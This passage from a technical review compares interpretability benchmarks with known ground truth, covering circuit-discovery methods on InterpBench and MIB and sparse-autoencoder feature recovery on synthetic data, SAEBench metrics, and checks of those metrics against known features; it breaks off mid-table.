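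Part of the reason for subnetwork probing's lower scores may be how it was scored. The standard version selects components, but the benchmark scores edges, so Gupta and colleagues counted an edge as selected whenever the method had selected both of its ends. If the true circuit runs from a head to an MLP and then to the output, a method that selects exactly the right components is also counted as selecting a direct edge from the head to the output, which is not in the circuit. The edgewise version avoids this problem and came much closer to ACDC. The difference between the edgewise version and ACDC was still significant at p = 0.028, but this was one of ten pairwise comparisons, and the measured effect was small.

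Gupta and colleagues also say that EAP with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC on these tasks. The test doesn't establish that, because with only 16 models it could easily miss a moderate difference.

They suspect that the training put some methods at a disadvantage. They found very small gradients in the models, possibly because training had continued until the models passed every swap test. A model can be so confident in its answer that a slight change in an activation hardly affects the loss, even though a complete swap would change the answer. Plain EAP and subnetwork probing depend on gradients, while ACDC makes the swap and measures the result. Averaging the gradient over several points can include points outside the flat region, which would explain why integrated gradients helped.

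Small gradients alone can't fully explain plain EAP's low ranking, however. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which would stay the same if every gradient were a thousand times smaller. The gradients must have shrunk more for some edges than for others, or become small enough for rounding errors to matter. If the training caused either problem, the low ranking is better evidence about these models than about EAP's accuracy on natural ones.

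### Activity outside the circuit

The strictness loss also has a loophole, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. It stops swaps of components outside the circuit from changing the output, but those components can still contribute a constant. In the earlier example, suppose A computes 3x − 5 and B is always 7, so the output is still 3x + 2. Swapping B or replacing it with its average has no effect, because B is 7 on every input. But setting B to zero changes the output for x = 1 from 5 to −2.

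The trained models show the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing single components outside the circuit with their averages changed almost nothing, but replacing some of them with zeros had large effects. The effects were worst in a model that reports the fraction of opening tokens so far minus the fraction of closing ones, where half of the components outside the circuit each changed at least 75 per cent of the outputs when set to zero.

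Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable because a component may never take that value. Whether a constant contribution belongs in the circuit depends on the question being asked, since it carries no information about the input but the model can't give the right answer without it.

A method that uses zero ablation may therefore lose points on the benchmark for correctly detecting that a component matters. On compiled models, however, zero ablation can work better. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did poorly on their two Tracr tasks when it used activations from corrupted inputs, but recovered the circuits perfectly, at any threshold above zero, when it used zeros. A researcher who chose a type of ablation by testing on compiled models could thus choose one that conflicts with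 InterpBench's answer key. Seth and colleagues report that changing the type of ablation can even reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

A more serious problem appears when all the components outside the circuit are ablated together. If the circuit performs the task alone, the model should still give the right answers. With the other components' activations replaced by their averages, the classification models were right between 63 and 100 per cent of the time. The model for the "fraction of x" task never came within 0.05 of the right answer, and only 84 per cent of its outputs came within 0.25, a large error for a number between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues reply that replacing so many activations at once can push any model into states it never normally reaches, and that natural models have the same problem.

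The training may also be partly responsible, because the original strictness loss swapped only one outside component at a time. Suppose a network outputs A + (B − C)(D − E), where A is 3x + 2 and each of the other four components equals x. Both brackets are zero, and swapping any one of the four changes only one bracket, so the output stays the same. If we swap B and D together, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, each bracket becomes 3 and the output rises from 5 to 14.

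For the 69 models they added after the main evaluation, Gupta and colleagues swapped each component outside the circuit with 50 per cent probability, making all the chosen swaps at once. They wanted to discourage backup behaviour, in which unswapped components compensate for swapped ones. They did not do this for the 16 models behind the published rankings.

### A second look at the rankings

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran the five methods on 15 InterpBench models and one new model. Each value is the median over the 16 models. In the last two columns, no method could select a circuit larger than the true one. Precision is the share of selected edges that are correct, and recall is the share of true edges that the method found.

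| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients lead again, but plain EAP, which came last in the original evaluation, is now close behind. The two results don't contradict each other, because the set of models was different and Tan and colleagues used other models to choose each method's settings. But the results make it harder to argue that small gradients in InterpBench models are a general obstacle for EAP.

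The ranking of methods also depends on how the curve is drawn. The AUROC values in the table use every available threshold. When Tan and colleagues evaluated circuits at ten fixed sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, EAP with integrated gradients replaced ACDC as the method with the highest median. Some of these sizes make little sense for such small models, since in a model with 110 edges the three smallest don't allow even one edge.

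A method can have an AUROC of 0.95 or more and still miss many true edges, because circuits are sparse. Every method found fewer than 60 per cent of the true edges when its circuit could be no larger than the real one. The median circuit contained 5.7 per cent of the edges, or 57 out of 1,000. With an AUROC of 0.95, a true edge ranks, on average, below 5 per cent of the 943 false ones, or about 47 edges, so a list of the top 57 can contain many mistakes.

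Tan and colleagues also found less variety in the benchmark than its size suggests. Of the 84 Tracr-based models they considered, they excluded 48 because each had the same circuit as one of eight others, and one more because the released model was defective. Many of the tasks apply a single function to each number, such as squaring it or taking its sine, and a compiled program can do this with one lookup table, whatever the function. They also tried to add new circuits by using the strict training method on 30 further programs, but 21 of the resulting transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs.

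They needed the extra models because they used known circuits as training data. They trained a graph neural network, which processes components and their connections, on 25 models, then used it to predict the circuits of the 16 test models. Its median AUROC was 0.946 at the ten fixed sizes, competitive with the established methods. However, it found only 46 per cent of the true edges when limited to circuits of the true size. A method trained this way could also learn patterns specific to strictly trained models, and testing it on other models from the same benchmark would not reveal the problem.

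### One known circuit among natural models

MIB, Mueller and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, mostly uses language models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks that include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. The true circuits in these models are unknown, so MIB scores methods by faithfulness, a proxy that measures how much of the model's behaviour remains when everything outside the proposed circuit is ablated. Mueller and colleagues also followed InterpBench's example and trained one IOI model with a known circuit, for which they could report AUROC.

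A version of EAP with integrated gradients scored highest on this model, at 0.81. Plain EAP, using activations from corrupted inputs, scored 0.73. Exact patching, which replaces each edge in turn and measures the actual effect, scored only 0.28, which is surprising because EAP is meant to approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did poorly because they ran it on fewer examples, as it is slow, and because the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many are replaced together. The second reason applies equally to EAP, so it can't explain why the approximation did better. Random scoring got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, and there is only one model of this kind, so small differences between methods mean little.

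Another part of MIB shows that a bad result is harder to interpret without a planted answer. Mueller and colleagues tested methods for locating a variable inside a model, including the carried 1 in two-digit addition. On Google's Gemma 2, the methods did no better than chance at locating the carry. They may have failed, perhaps because the model stores the carry in a form they can't detect, or there may be no carry to find because the model adds numbers another way. Researchers could have ruled out the second explanation by training a network to add by carrying.

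MIB became the basis of a public competition, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Entries that combined several search methods, or filtered out components with unstable effects, did particularly well at finding circuits, which the organisers judged by faithfulness.

### Several circuits in one model

Each InterpBench model performs one task, while most components of a language model probably take part in many. Gupta and colleagues regard this as a major limitation and propose training models that contain many circuits. Anders and Garriga-Alonso took up the idea in a 2024 post, *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, where "polysemantic" describes components that serve more than one purpose. Gupta and colleagues used a suggestion from Anders and Garriga-Alonso when training the 69 later models. They added the three losses together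 and updated the weights once, instead of separately for each loss, which made training more stable.

A model trained to follow several circuits needs a separate answer key for each task. Suppose one head helps with both sorting and counting, while another only helps with counting. A search for the sorting circuit should return the first head and leave out the second, even though the model uses both. The strictness loss would also have to depend on the task, penalising the second head for affecting sorted lists but not counts.

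## When the features are known in advance, do sparse autoencoders recover them?

Circuit discovery methods choose from the known components of a transformer's architecture, such as attention heads and MLPs. No such list exists for the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for. A layer with 768 dimensions has infinitely many possible directions, and nobody knows how many of them a natural model uses as features. Researchers have therefore tested SAEs on artificial activations, which they make by adding together directions they chose.

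### Toy models of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, invented features in order to find out whether superposition really occurs. They gave a small network a list x of features, each of which was 0 with a chosen probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into a smaller number of dimensions and then restore it:

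h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here h is the squeezed version, x′ is the restored list, b is a list of biases, and column i of W is the direction the network uses for feature i. The network learns W during training. When the features were usually present, a network with five features and two dimensions gave one dimension to each of the two most important features and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, the network began to store more than two of them in overlapping directions.

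The smallest case has two features in one dimension. Let W be (1, −1) and b be zero. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the network restores (0.8, 0), because ReLU sets the second output from −0.8 to zero. If only the second is present, with a value of 0.5, then h is −0.5 and the network restores (0, 0.5). The network makes a mistake only when both are present. With these values, h is 0.3 and the output is (0.3, 0). If each feature independently appears in 1 per cent of inputs, both appear in one input out of 10,000, so sharing the dimension causes few errors. Elhage and colleagues found such opposite pairs in their trained networks.

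They could study these networks because they knew what the features were. For natural models, they suggested sparse coding, which searches for a set of directions such that every activation is a sum of only a few of them.

### The first recovery test

Later that year, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE could do this. Instead of training a network to produce the activations, they generated them from random directions, using twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. Nearly all later tests use the same basic equation:

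a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_N d_N,

where a is an activation, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and cᵢ is its strength, which is zero when the feature is absent.

The SAE receives the activations but not the directions or strengths. Its encoder turns an activation into a list f with one number for each latent, and its decoder uses the list to rebuild the activation:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc), â = W_dec f + b_dec.

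The function σ sets most of the latents to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ |fⱼ|.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second, an L1 penalty, discourages the SAE from using many latents at once. Neither term rewards the SAE for finding the true directions. An SAE could in principle rebuild the activations well from other directions, and Sharkey and colleagues had half expected it to.

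The latents lined up with the true features, which slightly surprised the researchers. They took each feature's cosine similarity with its closest latent (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles) and averaged over all features. The average was high when λ was within a nearly tenfold range. It also stayed high when the SAE had up to eight times as many latents as there were features, although larger SAEs needed a larger λ. When λ was too small, the SAE rebuilt the activations accurately but recovered the features poorly.

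Several other people confirmed the result. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a replication named after the company where Sharkey and colleagues had worked, also noted that the original method had struggled on real models.

### How to score a recovery

Researchers now use several scores, and these can disagree about the same SAE. Explained variance measures how well it rebuilds the activations:

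explained variance = 1 − E‖a − â‖² / E‖a − ā‖²,

where E is an average over inputs and ā is the mean activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always outputs the mean scores 0. This calculation doesn't involve the true features, so researchers can also use it on natural models.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) compares the directions of latents and features. It pairs them one to one so that their total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the absolute cosine similarities of the pairs.

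F1 measures how well each latent detects the feature closest to it in direction. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that occur when that feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Accuracy would be misleading, because a latent that never fires is 99 per cent accurate for a feature present in 1 per cent of inputs, even though its F1 is zero.

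Suppose there are three features at right angles to one another. Each is present in 10 of 100 inputs, and no two appear together. An SAE with three latents gives these results:

| Latent | Cosine with features 1, 2 and 3 | Fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | all 10 inputs with feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 1, 0 | 5 of the inputs with feature 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
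| C | 0.8, 0, 0.6 | all 20 inputs with feature 1 or 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

The best pairing for MCC is latent A with feature 1, B with feature 2 and C with feature 3, so the MCC is (1 + 1 + 0.6)/3, or 0.87. The average F1 is 0.78. F1 matches latent C to its closest feature, which is feature 1, so feature 1 has two detectors and feature 3 has none. Three identical copies of latent A would have an average F1 of 1 but an MCC of 1/3, so a high F1 doesn't show that an SAE has found all the features.

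### More features in fewer dimensions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that earlier tests had been too easy. Those tests typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, while an SAE for a language model often has 32 or more latents per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues therefore put 3,200 random feature directions into 100 dimensions, with about 20 features present in each activation. They set the SAEs' number of latents to 3,200 and the target number of active latents to 20 to match the data, although nobody knows these feature counts for a natural model.

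They tested four types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps the 20 strongest latents for each input. BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per input across a batch, so one input can have 15 active latents and another 25. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. A Matryoshka SAE has nested groups of latents, and each group has to reconstruct the activation on its own, which encourages the smallest group to learn the most common features.

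A feature counted as recovered if at least one latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none. Yet these last three methods had an explained variance of about 0.67, which many researchers would accept as reasonably good.

An SAE can reconstruct activations from the wrong directions because it has so many combinations to choose from. There are about 5 × 10⁵¹ ways to pick 20 directions out of 3,200, and in a space of only 100 dimensions, many of them come close to any given activation. Sharkey and colleagues had seen SAEs reconstruct activations well without recovering the true features when λ was set badly. The same thing happened here even though the SAEs had the right number of latents and the right target for how many should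 be active.

TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to identify nearly all the features, so the other three types failed because of their design or training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit leaves less room for alternative solutions. Its advantage can't come from a better match with the data, because the number of features present varied from input to input, typically by four or five, and BatchTopK allows for such variation while TopK does not. They warn against reading the result as a general recommendation for TopK, since its advantage disappeared when they tested it on a language model.

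### Common and rare features

In a second experiment, Korznikov and colleagues made some features far more common than others, as they probably are in language models. The rarest appeared about three times in a million activations and the most common in about 6 per cent of them. All four SAEs had an explained variance of around 0.71. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common.

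These percentages count every feature equally, however rare it is. Under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all feature appearances, and the most common 43 per cent account for almost 99 per cent. If TopK recovered exactly the most common features, it missed more than half of the features but only about 1 per cent of all feature appearances.

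That may be good enough if the SAE is meant to describe a typical activation. But Elhage and colleagues wanted to list every feature so that people could rule out certain kinds of harmful behaviour, and for this a rare feature matters as much as a common one. They also expected language models to have many rare features, because the models contain information about people whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens.

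Poor recovery of rare features can also result from too little training. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports an example from toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues. With 20 features and 20 dimensions, every feature could have had its own dimension, but when each feature was absent 99 per cent of the time, about 82 per cent of the features seemed to be in superposition. This happened because each feature had appeared in too few training batches for the network to learn it properly. A benchmark with very rare features needs enough training data to distinguish this problem from a real weakness in the SAE.

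### A larger benchmark with related features

Unlike the features Korznikov and colleagues used, real features are not independent. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a benchmark in which features can be correlated and can form hierarchies. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions.

To generate an activation, a program first draws a random number for each feature, and some of these numbers tend to rise and fall together. A feature turns on if its number exceeds a threshold, which is higher for rarer features. The program then applies the hierarchy. For example, a "golden retriever" feature can stay on only if "dog" is on, and "dog" and "bird" can't be on together because they are alternatives under "animal". Finally, the program draws a strength for each remaining feature and adds up their directions, scaled by those strengths, plus a small constant.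 The hierarchy has 128 trees, each with one feature at the top, 4 below it, 16 below those and 64 at the bottom, which together include 10,880 of the features.

The program corrects for the hierarchy, which would otherwise make the lower features too rare. Suppose "dog" should appear in 10 per cent of activations and "golden retriever" in 1 per cent. If the program drew "golden retriever" at 1 per cent and then removed it whenever "dog" was off, it would appear in only about 0.1 per cent of activations. The program therefore draws "golden retriever" at 10 per cent, with a further correction for competition between breeds.

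Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million activations. They varied the average number of active latents from 15 to 45 and repeated each setting five times. The true average number of active features was 34. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, with an F1 of up to about 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78, but reconstructed the activations poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well. Allowing more active latents raised recall but lowered precision, because latents fired more often both when their features were present and when they were absent.

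For comparison, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. These probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, so the activations contain enough information for a simple linear method to detect the features.

The comparison favours the probes in two ways. They are trained on labels that mark when each feature is present, whereas an SAE has to discover the features without them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tuned a threshold for each probe to maximise its F1, but counted a latent as firing whenever its value was above zero. A latent that responds weakly to unrelated features loses precision under this rule, even if a slightly higher threshold would have removed all the errors. Some of the gap between 0.88 and 0.974 may therefore come from the scoring.

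### Better reconstruction with worse features

The Matching Pursuit SAE had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1 scores. It picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. An ordinary SAE picks all its latents in a single step, so it can't pick some to correct the errors left by others.

To find out what went wrong, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As overlap increased, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, as expected on a harder task, but Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, even though their MCC and F1 fell.

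Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs exploit accidental overlaps between features. After a few subtractions, the remaining activation is partly a by-product of those overlaps, so a latent can reduce it without corresponding to any real feature. Explained variance and feature recovery moved in opposite directions as the researchers changed one property of the data, which is stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction than a single bad score would be. On a natural model, they could have measured only the improvement in reconstruction.

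MCC can also rise while F1 falls. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary more, every type of SAE learned more accurate directions but became worse at detecting when features were present. Strong appearances make a feature's direction easier to learn, but weak ones are hard to tell apart from the overlap of other features. The standard SAE with an L1 penalty, the oldest design, had the best MCC in this condition. Matryoshka SAEs kept their lead on both metrics when the researchers instead varied the correlations and the depth of the hierarchy.

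### Why the two benchmarks give different impressions

Korznikov and colleagues report that most SAEs find fewer than one feature in ten, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report an F1 of 0.88. The two results are less contradictory than they sound, because the benchmarks differ in almost every respect:

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 3,200 in 100 | 16,384 in 768 |
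| Features present at a time | about 20 | about 34 |
| How often a feature appears | 0.6%, or from 0.0003% to 6% | from 0.05% to 40% |
| Relations between features | none | correlation and hierarchy |
| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Measure of recovery | share of features with a cosine above 0.8 | MCC and F1 |

SynthSAEBench has more features, but they overlap less. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour is about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate would also be the average for a billion features in a language model with two billion parameters. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the average is about 0.36, so the smaller benchmark is harder in this respect, even though its features are independent.

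The rare features in the experiment with uneven rates are also much rarer than those in SynthSAEBench. During training on 200 million activations, the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench appears about 100,000 times. The experiment's rarest feature would appear only about 600 times in the same amount of data.

The score also depends on whether a measure uses a threshold or an average. If every feature had a matching latent with a cosine similarity of 0.79, the average would be 0.79, but the share of features above 0.8 would be zero. MCC averages over the 4,096 pairs it can form, whereas Korznikov and colleagues divide by the number of true features. An SAE could therefore get a perfect MCC on SynthSAEBench while leaving 12,288 features without a latent, but it would score about 25 per cent on their measure.

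Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench, and TopK again came first. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka came last on the benchmark where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found it the best. TopK's first place doesn't conflict with their results, because they hadn't included plain TopK in their comparison.

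Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement about Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many of its latents almost never fired when they allowed only a few to be active at once, and they reduced this problem by adding a term to the loss. They also adjusted JumpReLU's settings for synthetic data. Rankings on these benchmarks therefore compare particular training recipes, and the same type of SAE can rank first or last depending on who trains it.

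In the rerun, all four types scored higher with 100 active latents than with 20, and TopK reached 0.83. This score measures only the latents' directions, not when they fire, so it can rise even though an SAE that activates 100 latents must often activate wrong ones when only about 34 features are present at a time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also notes that direction scores and firing scores peak at different numbers of active latents. A researcher who tunes an SAE on synthetic data has to decide which of the two matters more.

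### Fewer latents than features

SynthSAEBench's most debatable choice is to recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. Such an SAE can't give every feature its own latent, so criticising it for imperfect recovery may seem unfair.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for language models are always in this position, because the models have more features than any SAE has latents. In their view, imperfect recovery by a narrow SAE is the problem researchers need to solve, and a benchmark that gave the SAE enough latents would hide it. Nobody can count a language model's features, but the assumption is plausible given how many people, places and topics the model has information about.

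A narrow SAE can reduce its error by learning distorted directions. Suppose it has a latent for "dog" but none for the four breeds in the data. Every dog belongs to exactly one breed, all breeds are equally common, and all five features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions. If the latent adds only the "dog" direction, the rebuilt activation lacks the breed, so the squared error is 1. If it adds "dog" plus a quarter of each breed's direction, the error falls to 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75. Training will therefore push the latent toward the mixture, whose cosine similarity with "dog" is only about 0.89. The latent still fires for every dog and for nothing else, so its F1 for "dog" is perfect.

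Chanin later measured how much the limited width matters in SynthSAEBench. He trained a decoder with 4,096 latents and gave it the features' true strengths, as if the encoder were perfect. Its MCC was about 0.87. The best SAE in the original paper scored 0.78, so much of its shortfall from 1 came from the number of latents and would have affected any SAE of that width trained in the usual way. He reports this in a comment on *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026) and adds that a different kind of reconstruction loss might raise the 0.87 limit.

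The narrow SAEs make the benchmark more like the real task but failures harder to explain, because a low MCC may come from the width, the type of SAE or the training. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by providing one latent for every feature, so the failure of three SAEs in their experiment with equal rates is clear evidence. Training SAEs of several widths on SynthSAEBench would show how much of the error disappears once there are enough latents.

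### How much better can an SAE do?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that the weakness lies in current SAEs, since the features in the benchmark are linear directions, which may not be true of every feature in a natural model. Later experiments support this conclusion. Chanin had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, repeatedly propose changes to the SAE, train it and write up the results. This raised the F1 from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin. The MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84, close to the apparent limit for that width.

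One of the changes came from a 2010 paper on sparse coding that Chanin had not known about. The encoder first estimates which latents should be active, then computes the reconstruction error and uses it to revise the estimate. A little revision helped. With more than three rounds, the SAE reconstructed the activations better but matched the true features less well, much like the Matching Pursuit SAEs.

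Bart Bussmann, who had independently set a group of Claude agents to work on the same benchmark, reported an F1 of 0.989. After the encoder has run, their solution switches off each active latent whose removal would hardly harm the reconstruction. The F1 is higher than that of the logistic regression probes, so 0.974 was not a ceiling, and an SAE without labels can detect its features almost perfectly on this benchmark.

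Some of the gains may come from overfitting to one synthetic data set. An agent that tries many variants and keeps the highest-scoring ones will also keep some that benefited from chance or from peculiarities of the 16,384 features. Chanin suspects this happened and plans to test the changes on synthetic models with different properties. His first trials on language models gave mixed results, and the revised encoder seemed to fail with the setting that had worked best on the synthetic data.

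## Do the scores used on real models track the truth where it is known?

MCC and F1 can't be used on a natural model, because they compare latents with planted features. Researchers instead use proxy metrics, which should be high if an SAE has found real features. To test a proxy metric, researchers can train many SAEs on activations with known features, rank the SAEs by how well they recovered those features, and check whether the metric ranks them in the same order.

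### Five scores for a sparse autoencoder

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compiled these metrics in *SAEBench*, which became the standard collection. They argue that no single metric is enough, because an SAE can score well on one without being useful. For example, an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but this would explain nothing.

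Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept. For the concept "this text is in French", it picks the k latents whose average activation differs most between French and other texts. It then trains a linear classifier on those latents and measures its accuracy on new texts. SAEBench has 35 such tasks and focuses on k = 1.

In automated interpretation, a language model reads some passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 other passages activate the latent, and its accuracy is the score. Ten of the 14 are random passages, so if none of them activates the latent, always answering "no" would score 0.71.

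RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models) tests whether latents can be used to edit one fact without changing others. For example, it copies some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language Parisians speak. A mask trained on 7,000 examples determines which latents to copy. The score averages two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others unchanged.

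Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Suppose it learns to recognise doctors from texts in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman, so it relies partly on gender. The test sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and measures accuracy on texts where gender and profession are unrelated:

SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before).

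If removal raises accuracy from 60 to 74 per cent and an unbiased classifier gets 95 per cent, the score is 14/35, or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several professions and removes the N latents that matter most to one classifier. The score is that classifier's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the others. If removing the "nurse" latents lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the others' by an average of 5, the score is 0.15.

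Karvonen and colleagues used these and other metrics to compare seven types of SAE, mostly on the small language model Gemma-2-2B. Matryoshka SAEs came first on five of the eight metrics at the usual levels of sparsity, although several other types reconstructed the activations better. The researchers concluded that better reconstruction doesn't reliably lead to better results on the other metrics. That conclusion depends on those metrics measuring something worthwhile, and SCR and TPP were two of the five on which Matryoshka SAEs came first.

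### How well can random directions do?

Korznikov and colleagues tested the metrics on SAEs that they had prevented from learning properly. They didn't know the language models' true features, but they knew which parts of the SAEs were random. If a score reflects what an SAE has learned, it should fall when part of the SAE can't learn. The 2018 test that randomised an image classifier's weights was based on similar reasoning.

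They made three kinds of restricted SAE. In the first, the decoder's directions were random and fixed, while the encoder learned as usual. In the second, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's directions were random and fixed, so training could change only the decoder and the thresholds at which latents fired. They trained these SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of text.

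The headline results are close. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretation against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing with RAVEL. But no single restricted SAE achieved all of these, as the detailed results for one type of SAE (BatchTopK) on layer 12 of Gemma show:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Editing |
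|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Decoder kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The restricted SAE that nearly matched the fully trained one on probing did much worse on editing, while a different restricted SAE matched it on editing but did worse on probing. The gap in probing was also larger at layer 19, where the fully trained SAE scored 0.81 and the best restricted one 0.76. Across all three layers, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing. Each SAE was run only three times, so the other 19 comparisons are weak evidence that the SAEs are equally good.

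At layer 19 and in Llama, trained and restricted SAEs both scored between 0.48 and 0.54 on editing. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to change the intended fact but leave all the others intact. The SAEs may therefore have tied there because none of them could make the edit. If so, the tie is weak evidence about what they learned.

Latents kept "near random" can also learn more than that phrase suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction, but a latent can partly match a feature without pointing straight at it. For example, a latent whose direction is 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a true feature at right angles to that start meets the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. That would be a substantial match,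 since two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Tightening the constraint reduces this room. When directions had to stay within 0.95 of their starting points, the highest possible similarity with such a feature was about 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, still close to the trained SAE's 0.72. A good editing score at this layer therefore doesn't require latents that point along the model's features. One reason may be that RAVEL's mask can choose among 73,728 latents, so it may find a combination that works even if no single latent represents the country.

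Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, in probing, some latents will match any concept by chance because there are so many of them. Automated interpretation scores were lower when the encoder itself was random. Only about 30 per cent of the latents in one such SAE scored above 0.7, although some of those had sensible descriptions, such as a kind of expression or topic.

The experiment shows that a high score on these metrics doesn't establish that an SAE has found the model's features. Trained SAEs may still have found them, since a good SAE and a bad one can both pass an easy test. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs.

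### Grading the metrics against known features

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared the metrics directly with a known ground truth. Chanin had helped develop both SAEBench and SynthSAEBench, the synthetic benchmark with 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic activations, covering five types at seven sparsity levels. He also made three damaged SAEs and a perfect "oracle" whose 4,096 latents exactly matched the directions and activations of the 4,096 most common features.

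Three of the metrics could be adapted to synthetic data. Sparse probing became a set of 92 questions such as "is feature 1,347 active?". Some questions combined two or three features, because a human concept may not match a single feature; "the letter L", for example, might be split between a capital-L feature and a lowercase one. In TPP, groups of four sibling features replaced professions, and in SCR, pairs of features replaced profession and gender. Automated interpretation and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so this experiment could not check them.

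Chanin then measured how closely each metric's ranking of the 35 trained SAEs agreed with the rankings by MCC, which scores the latents' directions, and by F1, which scores when they fire. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order:

| Metric and number of latents used or removed | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
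| Sparse probing, combined features, 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP, 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR, 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

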